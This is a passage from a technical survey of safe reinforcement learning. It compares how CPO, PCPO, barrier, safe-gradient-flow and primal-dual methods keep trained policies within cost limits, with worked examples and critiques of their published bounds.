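The left side is never smaller than the true cost of $\pi$, so any policy that meets this condition also meets the real limit. Keeping the old policy makes both added terms zero, so the update always has a solution if the first policy is feasible. By induction, every policy in the sequence is feasible and the return never falls.

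This argument requires exact values for the current cost, the cost advantages and $\epsilon_c$, and it allows only very small policy changes. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_c = 1$, $\beta$ is about 14,000, so a policy one unit below its limit could move by an average KL divergence of only $5\times10^{-9}$, unless the move also lowered the surrogate cost. Replacing $\epsilon_c$ with the largest absolute cost advantage rules out learning here too, because at usual discount factors a policy exactly at its limit cannot change at all.

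### Replacing the penalties with a trust region

CPO drops both penalties and limits the size of the step instead:

$$\max_\pi\; L_{\pi_k}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+L^c_{\pi_k}(\pi)\le d, \qquad \bar D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

In the two-door corridor, an agent that goes through each door with probability $p$ has expected cost $p^2$. Suppose the limit is 0.25 and the reward favours going through doors. At $p = 0.1$, the surrogate predicts that raising $p$ to 1 would bring the cost to 0.19, which is within the limit, but the true cost would be 1. A trust region of 0.01 prevents this by stopping the update at about $p = 0.145$, where the predicted cost is 0.019 and the true cost is 0.021.

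The update can still break the limit. From $p = 0.45$, which is feasible, the surrogate allows a move to $p = 0.5028$, and the true cost becomes 0.2528. The next update reduces the excess to less than 0.00001. The violation occurs without any sampling error, because the cost curves upwards in $p$ and a straight-line prediction always falls a little short of it.

Proposition 2 of Achiam and colleagues covers the worst case. If the update has a solution, the new policy satisfies

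$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

As with the return, the permitted excess is about 1,400 at $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_c = 1$. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted total above 100, so the proposition rules nothing out. Limiting the excess to 1 would require $\delta$ to be about $5\times10^{-9}$, two million times smaller, and an update could then shift only about 0.005% of the action probability on average. Even $\epsilon_c = 1$ is optimistic, because if one action leads to a trap that costs 1 at every later step, its cost advantage can approach 100, and the permitted excess grows in proportion.

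The excess is measured from the limit rather than from the previous policy's cost, so it does not accumulate across updates. But the proposition applies only while the update has a solution. If a policy's cost is well above the limit, there may be no policy within the trust region that satisfies the surrogate constraint, and the algorithm then uses a different rule.

### Computing the step, and recovering from a bad one

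Even the trust-region problem is too expensive to solve exactly for a neural network. CPO therefore approximates it near the current parameters $\theta_k$. Let $x$ be the change in the parameters, $g$ the gradient of the surrogate gain, $b$ the gradient of the surrogate cost, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence, and $u = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ the current excess, which is negative for a policy with room to spare. The approximate problem is

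$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad u + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12 x^\top H x\le\delta.$$

The divergence needs a quadratic approximation because both its value and its gradient are zero at the current policy. When both constraints bind, the solution is

$$x = \frac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}(g-\nu b).$$

Here $\nu$ sets the weight on cost, and $\lambda$ scales the step to fit the trust region. With a single cost, the algorithm has to find only these two numbers, however many parameters the network has. Achiam and colleagues give a formula for them and avoid inverting $H$ by using the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way of solving linear equations. A line search then shortens the step until the sampled estimates of the surrogate cost and the divergence satisfy their constraints.

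Within the trust region, the linear model can lower the cost by at most $\sqrt{2\delta\, b^\top H^{-1}b}$. If the current excess $u$ is larger than that, the problem has no solution and CPO takes a recovery step,

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

which spends the whole trust region on lowering the cost and ignores the reward. A policy slightly above its limit does not trigger this rule, because an ordinary update can often bring it back.

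Proposition 2 does not account for any of these approximations, so even its loose bound does not strictly cover the algorithm as implemented. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add a safety margin. In most of their experiments, they constrain the sum of the true cost and a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. A policy that keeps this larger cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it.

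### How well CPO has kept to its limits

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO in 2017 on simulated robots. One task rewarded running in a wide circle but required staying in a narrower safe zone. The other rewarded collecting green apples while avoiding red bombs. They mainly compared CPO with a primal-dual method that used the same trust-region updates but adjusted a penalty on cost during training. CPO brought the cost close to its limit and held it there in every task. The primal-dual method usually ended up within the limit but often exceeded it during training. With a four-legged robot on the circle task, the primal-dual method's cost rose sharply around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the penalty could not increase fast enough. A very high starting penalty kept a simpler agent within its limit but could greatly reduce its return.

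A fixed penalty weight did no better. On the circle task with the four-legged robot, policies trained with a weight of 1 had very high costs, while those trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward. These results are good evidence for recomputing the weight at every update. They are less informative about the true cost, because the main plots mostly show the enlarged cost that CPO constrained. In a separate test, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO came close to satisfying the true constraint even without the enlargement.

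Results in later comparisons vary with the difficulty of the task. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) trained agents to reach a target among five obstacles and measured the percentage of policies during training whose estimated cost was within the limit. For a point that moves freely in the plane, this was 99.88% with CPO, 26.68% with a primal-dual method whose Lagrange multiplier started at 0, and 85.37% with one whose multiplier started at 4. For a wheeled robot, the figures were 99.72%, 2.17% and 83.28%. However, their version of CPO replaced $H$ with the identity matrix, so it limited the distance between parameters rather than the divergence between policies, and Proposition 2 does not apply to it.

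CPO kept its average cost within budget on only one of the harder navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming used. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, report that policy optimization methods are often unstable near the constraint boundary, where an algorithm that tracks its limit operates most of the time. Even so, *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) lists improvement guarantees and violation bounds among the ideas that remain central to safe learning. Much of the later work is on better ways to stay inside the boundary or return to it.

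### Projecting back onto the constraint

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO), first take an ordinary TRPO step that ignores the cost, then move to the closest policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint. If the first step already satisfies the constraint, the second changes nothing. When the current policy is over its cost limit, PCPO can still use the reward to guide the update while it corrects the cost, whereas CPO's recovery step ignores the reward.

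From a feasible policy, PCPO has exactly the same worst-case bound as CPO. From an infeasible one, $\delta$ in the bound becomes

$$\delta + \frac{\max(0,u)^2}{2\,b^\top H^{-1}b}.$$

The added term is the divergence, in the quadratic approximation, between the current policy and the nearest one that satisfies the linearized constraint. If this divergence is 0.03 and the trust region is 0.01, the permitted excess is twice what it would be from a feasible start. PCPO can therefore start from an infeasible policy, but its guarantee gets weaker the further that policy is outside the limit.

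The proof relies on the fact that projecting onto a convex set does not move a point further from any point in that set. So if the reward step stays within $\delta$ of a feasible policy, the projected policy does too. The surrogate constraint is convex in the action probabilities, but the policies a neural network can represent generally do not form a convex set. The proof also swaps the two directions of the KL divergence, which is accurate only for small changes in probability. If an update lowers the probability of an action from 1% to zero, the divergence of the new policy from the old is about 0.01, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite.

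PCPO's projection, as printed, omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the predicted cost change, although the proof includes it. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and expected cost one unit below the limit, the printed version would allow a predicted increase of up to 100 units.

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on the robot tasks from the CPO paper and on two traffic problems, one of which limited how long a light could stay red. They report 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods on average, with about 15% more reward, and PCPO was the only method to learn policies within the limit on every task. With the trust region of 0.0001 that all methods used, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_c = 1$, the theorem would still permit an excess of 140, so it does not explain the good results. PCPO broke its limit slightly more often on the traffic problems, which Yang and colleagues attribute partly to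 constraint sets that are not convex.

### Barriers that keep the policy away from the limit

CPO and PCPO allow a policy to go right up to its limit, where a small error is enough to cross it. A logarithmic barrier makes the last part of the approach increasingly unattractive. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, apply this idea to learning from sampled episodes. For $m$ costs, write $h_i(\theta) = d_i - J_{c_i}(\pi_\theta)$ for the room left below limit $i$. Their algorithm climbs the function

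$$B_\eta(\theta) = J(\pi_\theta) + \eta\sum_{i=1}^m \log h_i(\theta), \qquad \nabla B_\eta = \nabla J + \sum_{i=1}^m\frac{\eta}{h_i}\,\nabla h_i.$$

The weight $\eta/h_i$ penalizes cost more heavily as the expected cost nears its limit. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.1 when the expected cost is one unit below the limit and 10 when it is 0.01 below. The barrier itself reduces return only slightly, since stationary points of $B_\eta$ lose at most $m\eta$ of return compared with the best feasible policy, apart from an error that depends on how well the policy class can represent good policies.

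A long step can cross the boundary despite the barrier. The algorithm therefore uses episodes to make a pessimistic estimate of the margin $h$ between the expected cost and its limit, and chooses a step short enough to stay within it. The number of episodes needed for an accurate gradient grows as $1/h^4$, so halving the margin requires 16 times as much data.

The safety theorem requires a known starting policy whose expected costs are below every limit by a definite margin. It also assumes that, wherever a policy is close to one or more limits, some change in its parameters moves it away from all of those limits at a rate of at least $\ell$. Without this assumption, the policies can come exponentially close to the boundary as $\eta$ shrinks. If both conditions hold and each update uses enough episodes, then with high probability every policy in the run stays within its limits. The proof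 establishes this by adding up the chances of failure over all costs and updates.

Ni and Kamgarpour also prove that the last policy is close to the best one overall, which the theorems for CPO and PCPO do not show. Their proof requires further conditions on the policy class. The standard softmax policy, which turns scores into action probabilities, violates one of these conditions as it becomes deterministic, so its parameters must stay within a bounded range.

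The theorem's bound on the amount of data is enormous. It grows with the sixth power of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the return, compared with the fourth power for a method that guarantees zero violation only on average over training. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that is a hundredfold difference, ignoring constants. The dependence on the discount factor $\gamma$ is far worse. For a single constraint, the bound contains $(1-\gamma)^{-22}$, which is $10^{44}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. A large $\ell$ would offset part of this, but with policy gradients of ordinary size, a factor of at least $10^{20}$ would remain. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether safe exploration inherently needs this much data or a better algorithm or proof would reduce the amount.

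In the experiment, on a small grid, the algorithm stayed safe with step sizes it calculated from samples. Two competing methods also stayed safe, but only after manual tuning. The result supports choosing step sizes automatically, though the problem was far smaller than the robot tasks.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, change how the algorithm measures distance between policies so that the trust region contains only safe ones. They claim that the constraints hold throughout training. If the algorithm has to estimate its costs, however, the region's boundary is only as accurate as those estimates.

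### A gradient step with a built-in safety margin

Mestres and colleagues take a more direct route, which they call Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Gradient Flow (RL-SGF). Let $V(\theta) = J_c(\pi_\theta) - d$, so that a policy is feasible when $V(\theta) \le 0$. With step size $h$ and a constant $\alpha$, each update chooses the parameters $y$ that maximize the predicted improvement in return minus $\|y-\theta\|^2/2h$, subject to

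$$\alpha h V(\theta) + \nabla V(\theta)^\top(y-\theta) + \frac{1}{2h}\|y-\theta\|^2\le 0.$$

The quadratic term is what CPO's linear constraint lacks. Suppose the gradient of $V$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, and $h \le 1/L$. Then the linear prediction underestimates the true cost by at most $\frac{L}{2}\|y-\theta\|^2$, and the quadratic term covers that error. Substituting the constraint gives

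$$V(y)\le V(\theta)+\nabla V(\theta)^\top(y-\theta)+\frac{1}{2h}\|y-\theta\|^2\le(1-\alpha h)V(\theta)\le 0,$$

provided the current policy is feasible and $\alpha h < 1$. With exact gradients, a safe policy therefore always leads to another safe policy. The lemma as printed assumes a limit on how fast the cost changes, but the argument needs the limit on its gradient.

In the corridor, the cost is $p^2$ and its gradient changes at rate 2, so $h$ can be 1/2. From $p = 0.45$ with $\alpha = 1$, the constraint allows $p$ to rise by only about 0.026, to 0.476. The new cost is about 0.226, below the limit of 0.25 that CPO's step exceeded.

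For estimated gradients, Mestres and colleagues calculate how many episodes each update needs for the next policy to be safe with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Here $\delta$ is a chance of error rather than a trust region. The number of episodes grows with the inverse square of a margin that combines the policy's distance below the limit with the squared length of the step. The result also covers a policy that starts slightly above its limit, if the excess is small compared with the squared length of the step.

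The stated probability applies to one update. To be 95% confident in all of 1,500 updates, $\delta$ must fall from 0.025 to about 0.000017, but this at most triples the number of episodes required, because that number depends on the logarithm of $\delta$. A harder problem is that the number required also depends on estimates from the same episodes. Mestres and colleagues recommend collecting more data until the condition holds, but each repeated check adds another chance of wrongly concluding that it does, which the stated probability does not account for.

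RL-SGF approaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point of the constrained problem, a weaker result than the near-optimality in Ni and Kamgarpour's theorem. The earlier *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also solves a series of convex quadratic problems and proves convergence to a stationary point. RL-SGF adds the guarantee on expected costs for the intermediate policies.

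In the obstacle experiments, 99.96% of RL-SGF's policies for the moving point and 99.83% of its policies for the wheeled robot were within the limit. These shares are barely higher than CPO's, but RL-SGF earned a clearly better return with the wheeled robot, −48.0 compared with CPO's −61.5. For the moving point, fewer than 0.4% of RL-SGF's policies were unsafe with only 10 episodes per update, and none were unsafe with 400.

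In these figures, "safe" means that a policy meets the cost constraint. Mestres and colleagues chose the cost so that, without discounting, such a policy avoids collisions with probability at least $1-\beta T$, where $T$ is the length of an episode and $\beta$ is a design parameter. For the moving point, $\beta = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, so a safe policy could still collide in up to half of its episodes. For the wheeled robot, $\beta = 0.05$, which makes the lower bound negative, so it guarantees nothing about collisions.

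### Approaching the feasible set from outside

Many training runs begin with a random policy that already exceeds the limit, so a guarantee for feasible policies doesn't apply to them. In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) instead aim for steady progress towards safety. Each round first solves a surrogate problem over policies that need not be representable by a neural network. The solution is guaranteed to move closer to the feasible set, and a neural network then learns to imitate it. Mattick and colleagues prove that this kind of process converges to the safe set, and report that even their simplest version matches or outperforms highly tuned competitors.

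This kind of convergence does not guarantee that early policies stay within the cost limit. Suppose, for illustration, that each round removed 10% of the excess cost. A policy that started 10 units over its limit would still be 1.2 units over after 20 rounds. If the network's imitation errors also added 0.1 units of cost in every round, the excess would settle at 1 unit rather than zero. The network therefore has to copy the surrogate solution closely.

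| Method | Does it need a feasible start? | What the proof takes as given | Which policies are within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, theoretical update | Yes | Exact costs and advantages | All of them |
| CPO, trust-region update | No, but each update must have a solution | Exact costs and advantages | All, up to a stated excess |
| PCPO | No, but the bound loosens outside the limit | Exact costs and advantages, a convex constraint set | All, up to a stated excess |
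| Logarithmic barrier | Yes, with a known margin | Enough episodes, an escape direction near the limits | All, with high probability |
| RL-SGF | Yes, or one only slightly over the limit | Enough episodes, smooth costs | Each next policy, with a stated probability |
| SafeMPO | No | Surrogate solutions that move towards the feasible set | Only in the long run |

### When the limit is zero

Some applications set the cost limit to zero. If costs cannot be negative, no policy can then be strictly below the limit, so the barrier method has no valid starting point. A zero-cost policy also minimizes the cost, so the cost gradient there is zero. RL-SGF's constraint then reduces to $\|y-\theta\|^2 \le 0$, and the algorithm stops at the first zero-cost policy it finds, however poor its return. Because the excess cost and the gradient are both zero, CPO's linear constraint becomes $0 \le 0$, which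 every step satisfies, so only the line search can prevent the next policy from incurring costs.

Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025) designed *SB-TRPO*, a trust-region method for this setting. They observe that existing methods often either fail to bring violations close to zero or become too cautious to do the task. Their update blends the direction that best improves the reward with the one that best lowers the cost. The blend keeps a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available and uses the rest of the step to improve the reward. With a fraction of one half, an update that could lower the predicted cost by at most 4 would have to lower it by at least 2. This ensures progress at each step without CPO's sudden switch to recovery, but it doesn't limit how high the policies' costs can be before they reach zero.

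## Convergence of methods that price constraint violations

An algorithm can penalize the agent for every unit of cost and adjust the penalty during training, instead of building the limit into each update. The primal-dual methods that Achiam and colleagues compared with CPO work this way. They are easy to add to an existing learning algorithm, and under suitable conditions they provably approach the best policy that stays within the limits. But many of the proofs cover an average over all the policies in a training run, which can stay within a limit even when half of those policies exceed it.

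### From a limit to a price

For a single cost, the Lagrangian combines the return and the constraint into one number:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the price per unit of expected cost above the limit $d$, and a policy below the limit earns a rebate at the same rate. At a fixed price, maximizing $\mathcal{L}$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$, because the return and the cost are both expected sums over the same steps. The primal-dual loop alternates between two updates:

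1. Improve the policy for the reward $r - \lambda c$.
2. Change the price to $\big[\lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big]_+$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

The penalty rises while the policy exceeds its limit and falls while the policy is below it, but never drops below zero. The delivery robot from earlier had a fixed penalty of 10 per collision and still tripled its collisions. Under this loop, the penalty would keep rising as long as the average number of collisions stayed above the limit.

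### Why the right price exists

Let $D(\lambda) = \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$ be the highest penalized value any policy can achieve with multiplier $\lambda$. It is never below the optimum $J^*$ of the constrained problem, because the penalty term never lowers the value of a feasible policy. It is also a maximum of functions linear in $\lambda$, so minimizing it over $\lambda$ is a convex problem even when the original problem is not. The duality gap is the difference between this minimum and $J^*$. If the gap is zero, then for some $\lambda$ the unconstrained problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one.

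Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero for bounded rewards and costs under Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have costs strictly below every limit. The proof uses the concavity of $P(d)$, the best return at limit $d$. Given the best policies for two different limits, some policy has an occupancy measure (the share of time spent in each state-action pair) equal to the average of theirs, so its return and cost are also the averages of theirs. $P$ at the midpoint of the two limits is therefore at least the average of its values at those limits.

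A concave curve has a straight line that touches it at $d$ and lies on or above it everywhere else. Slater's condition ensures that this line is not vertical. If $\lambda^*$ is its slope, then every policy satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le P\big(J_c(\pi)\big) \le P(d) + \lambda^*\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda^*) \le P(d) = J^*$ for every policy. Hence $D(\lambda^*) \le J^*$, and the gap is zero. The argument requires averages of occupancy measures to be available, but it does not require the return to be concave in the action probabilities. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) accordingly rules out non-convexity as the source of difficulty in these problems.

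Slater's condition also limits how high the price can go. If a policy $\bar\pi$ is below the limit by $\xi$, then $J^* = D(\lambda^*) \ge J(\bar\pi) + \lambda^*\xi$, so

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J^* - J(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this bound to cap the price during training. With finitely many states and actions, the problem is a linear program and has no duality gap even if Slater's condition fails, but the bound on the price then no longer holds. For example, if the limit is zero and one action earns 1 at a cost of 0.01, only a price of at least 100 deters the agent from taking it. With a cap of 50, the agent would permanently violate the limit.

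The result depends on a single known set of transition probabilities. If the constraint must hold for every model in a set of possible models, the worst model can change with the policy, and costs are no longer linear in one occupancy measure. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap that disappears when the uncertainty is removed. The result also needs an additional condition when the constraints are on risk, as *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) shows for one family of risk measures.

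### What a restricted policy class loses

A neural network cannot represent every policy, and the set of occupancy measures it can produce may not be convex. In the two-door corridor, suppose that going through the first door has a cost of 1, going through both gives a reward of 1, and the cost limit is 0.5. The best policy goes through the first door half the time and always goes through the second, for a return of 0.5. An agent that cannot tell the doors apart must use the same probability $p$ at both, so its return is $p^2$ and its cost is $p$. The best it can do within the limit is $p = 0.5$, which gives a return of 0.25.

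Suppose an agent chooses $p$ between 0 and 1 and earns $p^2$, subject to the constraint $p \le 0.5$. The best allowed choice is $p = 0.5$, which earns 0.25. No penalty weight $\lambda \ge 0$ leads the agent to that choice, because $p^2 - \lambda(p - 0.5)$ is always largest at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. This maximum is smallest at $\lambda = 1$, where it equals 0.5, so the duality gap is $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$.

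Paternain and colleagues prove that using a neural network for the policy loses little value if the network can closely imitate any policy. Suppose that rewards and costs are at most 1 in absolute value, and that for every policy, some network parameters give action probabilities that differ from the policy's by at most $\epsilon$ in total in every state. They state that the best dual value for the network is then at most $(1 + \lambda_\epsilon)\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below $J^*$, where $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier for a slightly tighter limit.

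The printed bound is too small by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it takes a wrong action, and nothing afterward. Suppose also that the cost limit is loose enough for the constraint's multiplier to be zero, and that every policy in the class takes the wrong action with probability at least 0.005, which corresponds to $\epsilon = 0.01$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best return falls from 100 to about 67, but the printed bound allows a loss of only 1. The error comes from converting occupancy measures to returns, which multiplies differences by $1/(1-\gamma)$. With the factor restored, a more expressive network still loses less, but it must be far more accurate than the printed bound suggests.

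Paternain and colleagues also acknowledge that common policy networks are not universal in the required sense, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. Such a network cannot represent an even choice between swerving left and right. In their experiment, an agent had to reach a goal across one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap grew as they grouped more states under a shared policy, and with very coarse groups the agent failed to learn the task.

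### The right price can give the wrong policy

Consider a problem with one state and one decision per episode. Action 1 has reward 1 and cost 1, action 0 has neither, and the cost limit is 0.5. If the agent takes action 1 with probability $p$, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(p,\lambda) = p - \lambda(p - 0.5) = p\,(1-\lambda) + 0.5\lambda.$$

The best policy is $p = 0.5$, with a return of 0.5, and the best price is 1. The agent always takes action 1 at lower prices and never takes it at higher ones. At exactly 1, every value of $p$ is equally good, including $p = 1$, which exceeds the limit by 0.5. Finding the best price is therefore not enough to find the best policy. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call the mistake of assuming otherwise the scalarization fallacy.

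Suppose the price starts at 0.98, the step size is 0.1, and the agent solves each priced problem exactly. The agent takes action 1, so the price rises by 0.05 to 1.03. It then takes action 0, the price falls back to 0.98, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The average policy is optimal, but every second policy breaks the limit by 0.5. A smaller step size narrows the range of the price, but the policies still alternate between always taking action 1 and never taking it.

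This limits what convergence of the price can guarantee. Paternain and colleagues analyse dual descent, a version of the loop that solves the priced problem almost exactly before each price update. Their theorem bounds the number of updates needed to bring the dual value close to $J^*$. In the one-state problem, the dual value at price 1 equals $J^*$ whichever policy the solver returns. The procedure can also take a lot of computation. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a starting price one unit from the best, the theorem can require up to about 2,500 price updates to keep each of its two optimization errors below 1, and each update requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

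Changing the policy gradually does not stop the oscillation either. Write $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and update both variables at once with the same step size:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,(1-\lambda), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(p - 0.5).$$

Now consider the quantity

$$E = \log(1+e^x) - \tfrac{x}{2} + \tfrac12(\lambda-1)^2,$$

which is smallest at the solution, $p = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$. Its gradient is $(p - 0.5,\ \lambda - 1)$, and each update moves at a right angle to this gradient. Because $E$ is convex, such a move can never lower it. Unless the algorithm starts at the solution, it therefore circles around it or drifts outwards until the price reaches one of its bounds.

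### What a stationary point leaves out

Researchers have proved three kinds of convergence for these loops, and the weakest applies to the widest class of policies. For neural networks and other general parameterizations, the earlier theorems that Ding and colleagues reviewed in 2022 show convergence to a stationary point or a locally optimal policy. Several of these proofs assume that the policy learns much faster than the penalty for violating constraints changes, so the penalty is nearly constant while the policy learns. They usually establish convergence only in the limit, not how long it takes.

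At a stationary point, no small change in the parameters improves the priced objective to first order. A much better policy may still exist further away, and the stationary point need not even be feasible. Suppose a machine has two switches that the agent cannot tell apart, so it flips each with the same probability $p$. The cost is 0.6 if it flips neither, 1 if it flips exactly one, and 0 if it flips both. The expected cost is

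$$0.6(1-p)^2 + 2p(1-p) = 0.6 + 0.8p - 1.4p^2.$$

This rises from 0.6 at $p = 0$ to about 0.71 at $p \approx 0.29$, then falls to 0 at $p = 1$. With a limit of 0.5 and no reward, a gradient method that starts at $p = 0.1$ moves to $p = 0$ and stays there, exceeding the limit by 0.1. Raising the price only makes it reach $p = 0$ faster. If the same amounts were subtracted from the reward instead of counting toward the limit, the agent would end at a feasible policy with a return of −0.6, although $p = 1$ gives a return of 0.

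If the price settles strictly below its cap, the policy must be within the limit, because otherwise the price would still be rising. If the price keeps rising or stays at its cap, either the policy is stuck at an infeasible end point or the cap is too low.

### Global convergence, on average

The second kind of result removes these traps by giving every state its own action probabilities. The 2022 method of Ding and colleagues, natural policy gradient primal-dual (NPG-PD), uses a softmax policy with a separate score for every state-action pair. Its policy update is

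$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta_1}{1-\gamma}\,A_{\lambda_t}(s,a)\Big),$$

where $A_{\lambda_t}$ is the advantage for the reward $r - \lambda_t c$. An ordinary policy gradient changes rarely visited states very slowly. This update changes each state according to its advantages alone, however seldom the current policy visits it.

For rewards and costs between 0 and 1, Slater margin $\xi$, and $T$ updates with suitable step sizes, they prove

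$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(J^* - J(\pi_t)\big) \le \frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}, \qquad \Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(J_c(\pi_t)-d\big)\Big]_+ \le \frac{2/\xi+4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}.$$

Halving the error takes four times as many updates. The bounds do not grow with the number of states or actions, but they are loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first bound is $70{,}000/\sqrt T$. Returns lie between 0 and 100, so this bound is uninformative until 490,000 updates, and it guarantees an average loss of at most 1 only after 4.9 billion. These counts assume that the algorithm knows each policy's values exactly.

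Each policy update improves the return minus the priced cost at the current price, but either part can get worse on its own. The proof therefore follows averages. Its first half shows that the policies move closer to the optimal policy, as measured by the KL divergence, whenever the priced objective is poor. Because this distance cannot fall below zero, the priced objective cannot be poor for long on average. The second half uses the price. If the price starts at zero and never reaches its cap, adding up its changes gives

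$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(J_c(\pi_t)-d\big) \le \frac{\lambda_T}{\eta T}.$$

A bounded price thus implies a small average violation. Ding and colleagues need a longer argument to allow for the cap, but the inequality shows how cancellation arises. The price is a running total of violations minus slack, so it no longer reflects a violation once a later, overly cautious policy has offset it.

The alternating policies in the one-state problem satisfy both of the theorem's bounds perfectly. Ding and colleagues also show that training with a slightly stricter limit can bring the average violation to zero, but this does not limit the violations of individual policies.

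The bounds cover the earlier mixture policy, which draws one of the $T$ policies at random, but Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that it requires storing every policy. If each operator of the one-state system drew one policy and kept it, half of them would exceed the limit by 0.5 in every episode. In a small known model, one can instead average the policies' occupancy measures and normalize in each state to get a single stationary policy, here $p = 0.5$. For a large neural network, nobody can store or estimate the occupancy measure of every state-action pair.

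### Convergence of the last policy

The third kind of result covers the policy that remains at the end of training. Regularization makes this possible by removing the ties and sudden jumps of the one-state problem. In their 2023 paper, Ding and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{L}_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big) + \tau\,\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \frac{\tau}{2}\lambda^2,$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the discounted entropy of the policy, which is larger when the policy is more random. The policy maximizes this function while the price minimizes it. In the one-state problem, the best response to a price becomes

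$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-\lambda)/\tau}},$$

a smooth curve instead of a jump from 1 to 0. Both regularizing terms also pull the updates inwards, which damps the oscillation if the steps are small enough.

The solution of the regularized problem slightly violates the constraint. With $\tau = 0.08$, the policy settles at $p \approx 0.578$ and the price $\lambda$ at 0.975, so the cost exceeds its limit by 0.078. The excess is exactly $\tau\lambda$, because the penalty on high prices holds the price below the level that would enforce the limit. Training with a limit of 0.42 instead of 0.5 corrects this and gives $p = 0.5$. Ding and colleagues prove more generally that, with a suitably tightened limit and enough updates, the last policy satisfies the original constraint and loses only a little return.

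The regularized method, RPG-PD, needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^6$ updates, up to logarithmic factors, to bring both the loss of return and the violation below $\epsilon$. The average in NPG-PD needs only $1/\epsilon^2$. RPG-PD needs more because the regularization $\tau$ and the step size must be reduced together. A larger $\tau$ biases the solution, and a smaller one makes the policy sensitive to the price. With $\tau = 0.08$, a price that is 0.01 too low changes $p$ from 0.5 to 0.53, while with $\tau = 0.001$ the same error raises it to more than 0.9999.

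Their second method, OPG-PD, is optimistic, meaning it uses the previous gradient to predict the next step, then takes the actual step using the gradient at the predicted point. It needs no regularization, and its distance to the set of solutions shrinks by a constant factor per update. The theorem requires that the starting distribution give every state positive probability and that all optimal policies visit states with the same frequencies.

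The constant factor can be extremely close to one. With 10 states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, a uniform starting distribution and a Slater margin of 1, halving the theorem's measure of squared distance would take more than $10^{19}$ updates, even with favourable values for its unspecified constants. OPG-PD did much better in an experiment with a step size of 0.1, where it hardly oscillated and reached the highest reward of the four methods tested. RPG-PD earned slightly less but also ended within the limit, whereas the last policy from NPG-PD violated it. With at least two actions, the theorem permits a step size of 0.1 only if $\gamma$ is at most about 0.07.

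Later work has lowered the complexity of guaranteeing the last policy. Müller and colleagues (2024) aimed to learn without letting one policy's slack cancel another's violation. Their method needs no coverage of the states, but Lu and colleagues list its complexity as $1/\epsilon^{10}$ and say it applies only to episodes of fixed length. Another approach returns to dual descent and regularizes the problem at each fixed multiplier with entropy, so that it has a single solution. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) proves a rate of $1/\epsilon$ for such a method, up to logarithmic factors, when entropy is part of the objective. For the original problem, without entropy, the regularization weight $\tau$ must shrink with $\epsilon$, which raises the number of updates.

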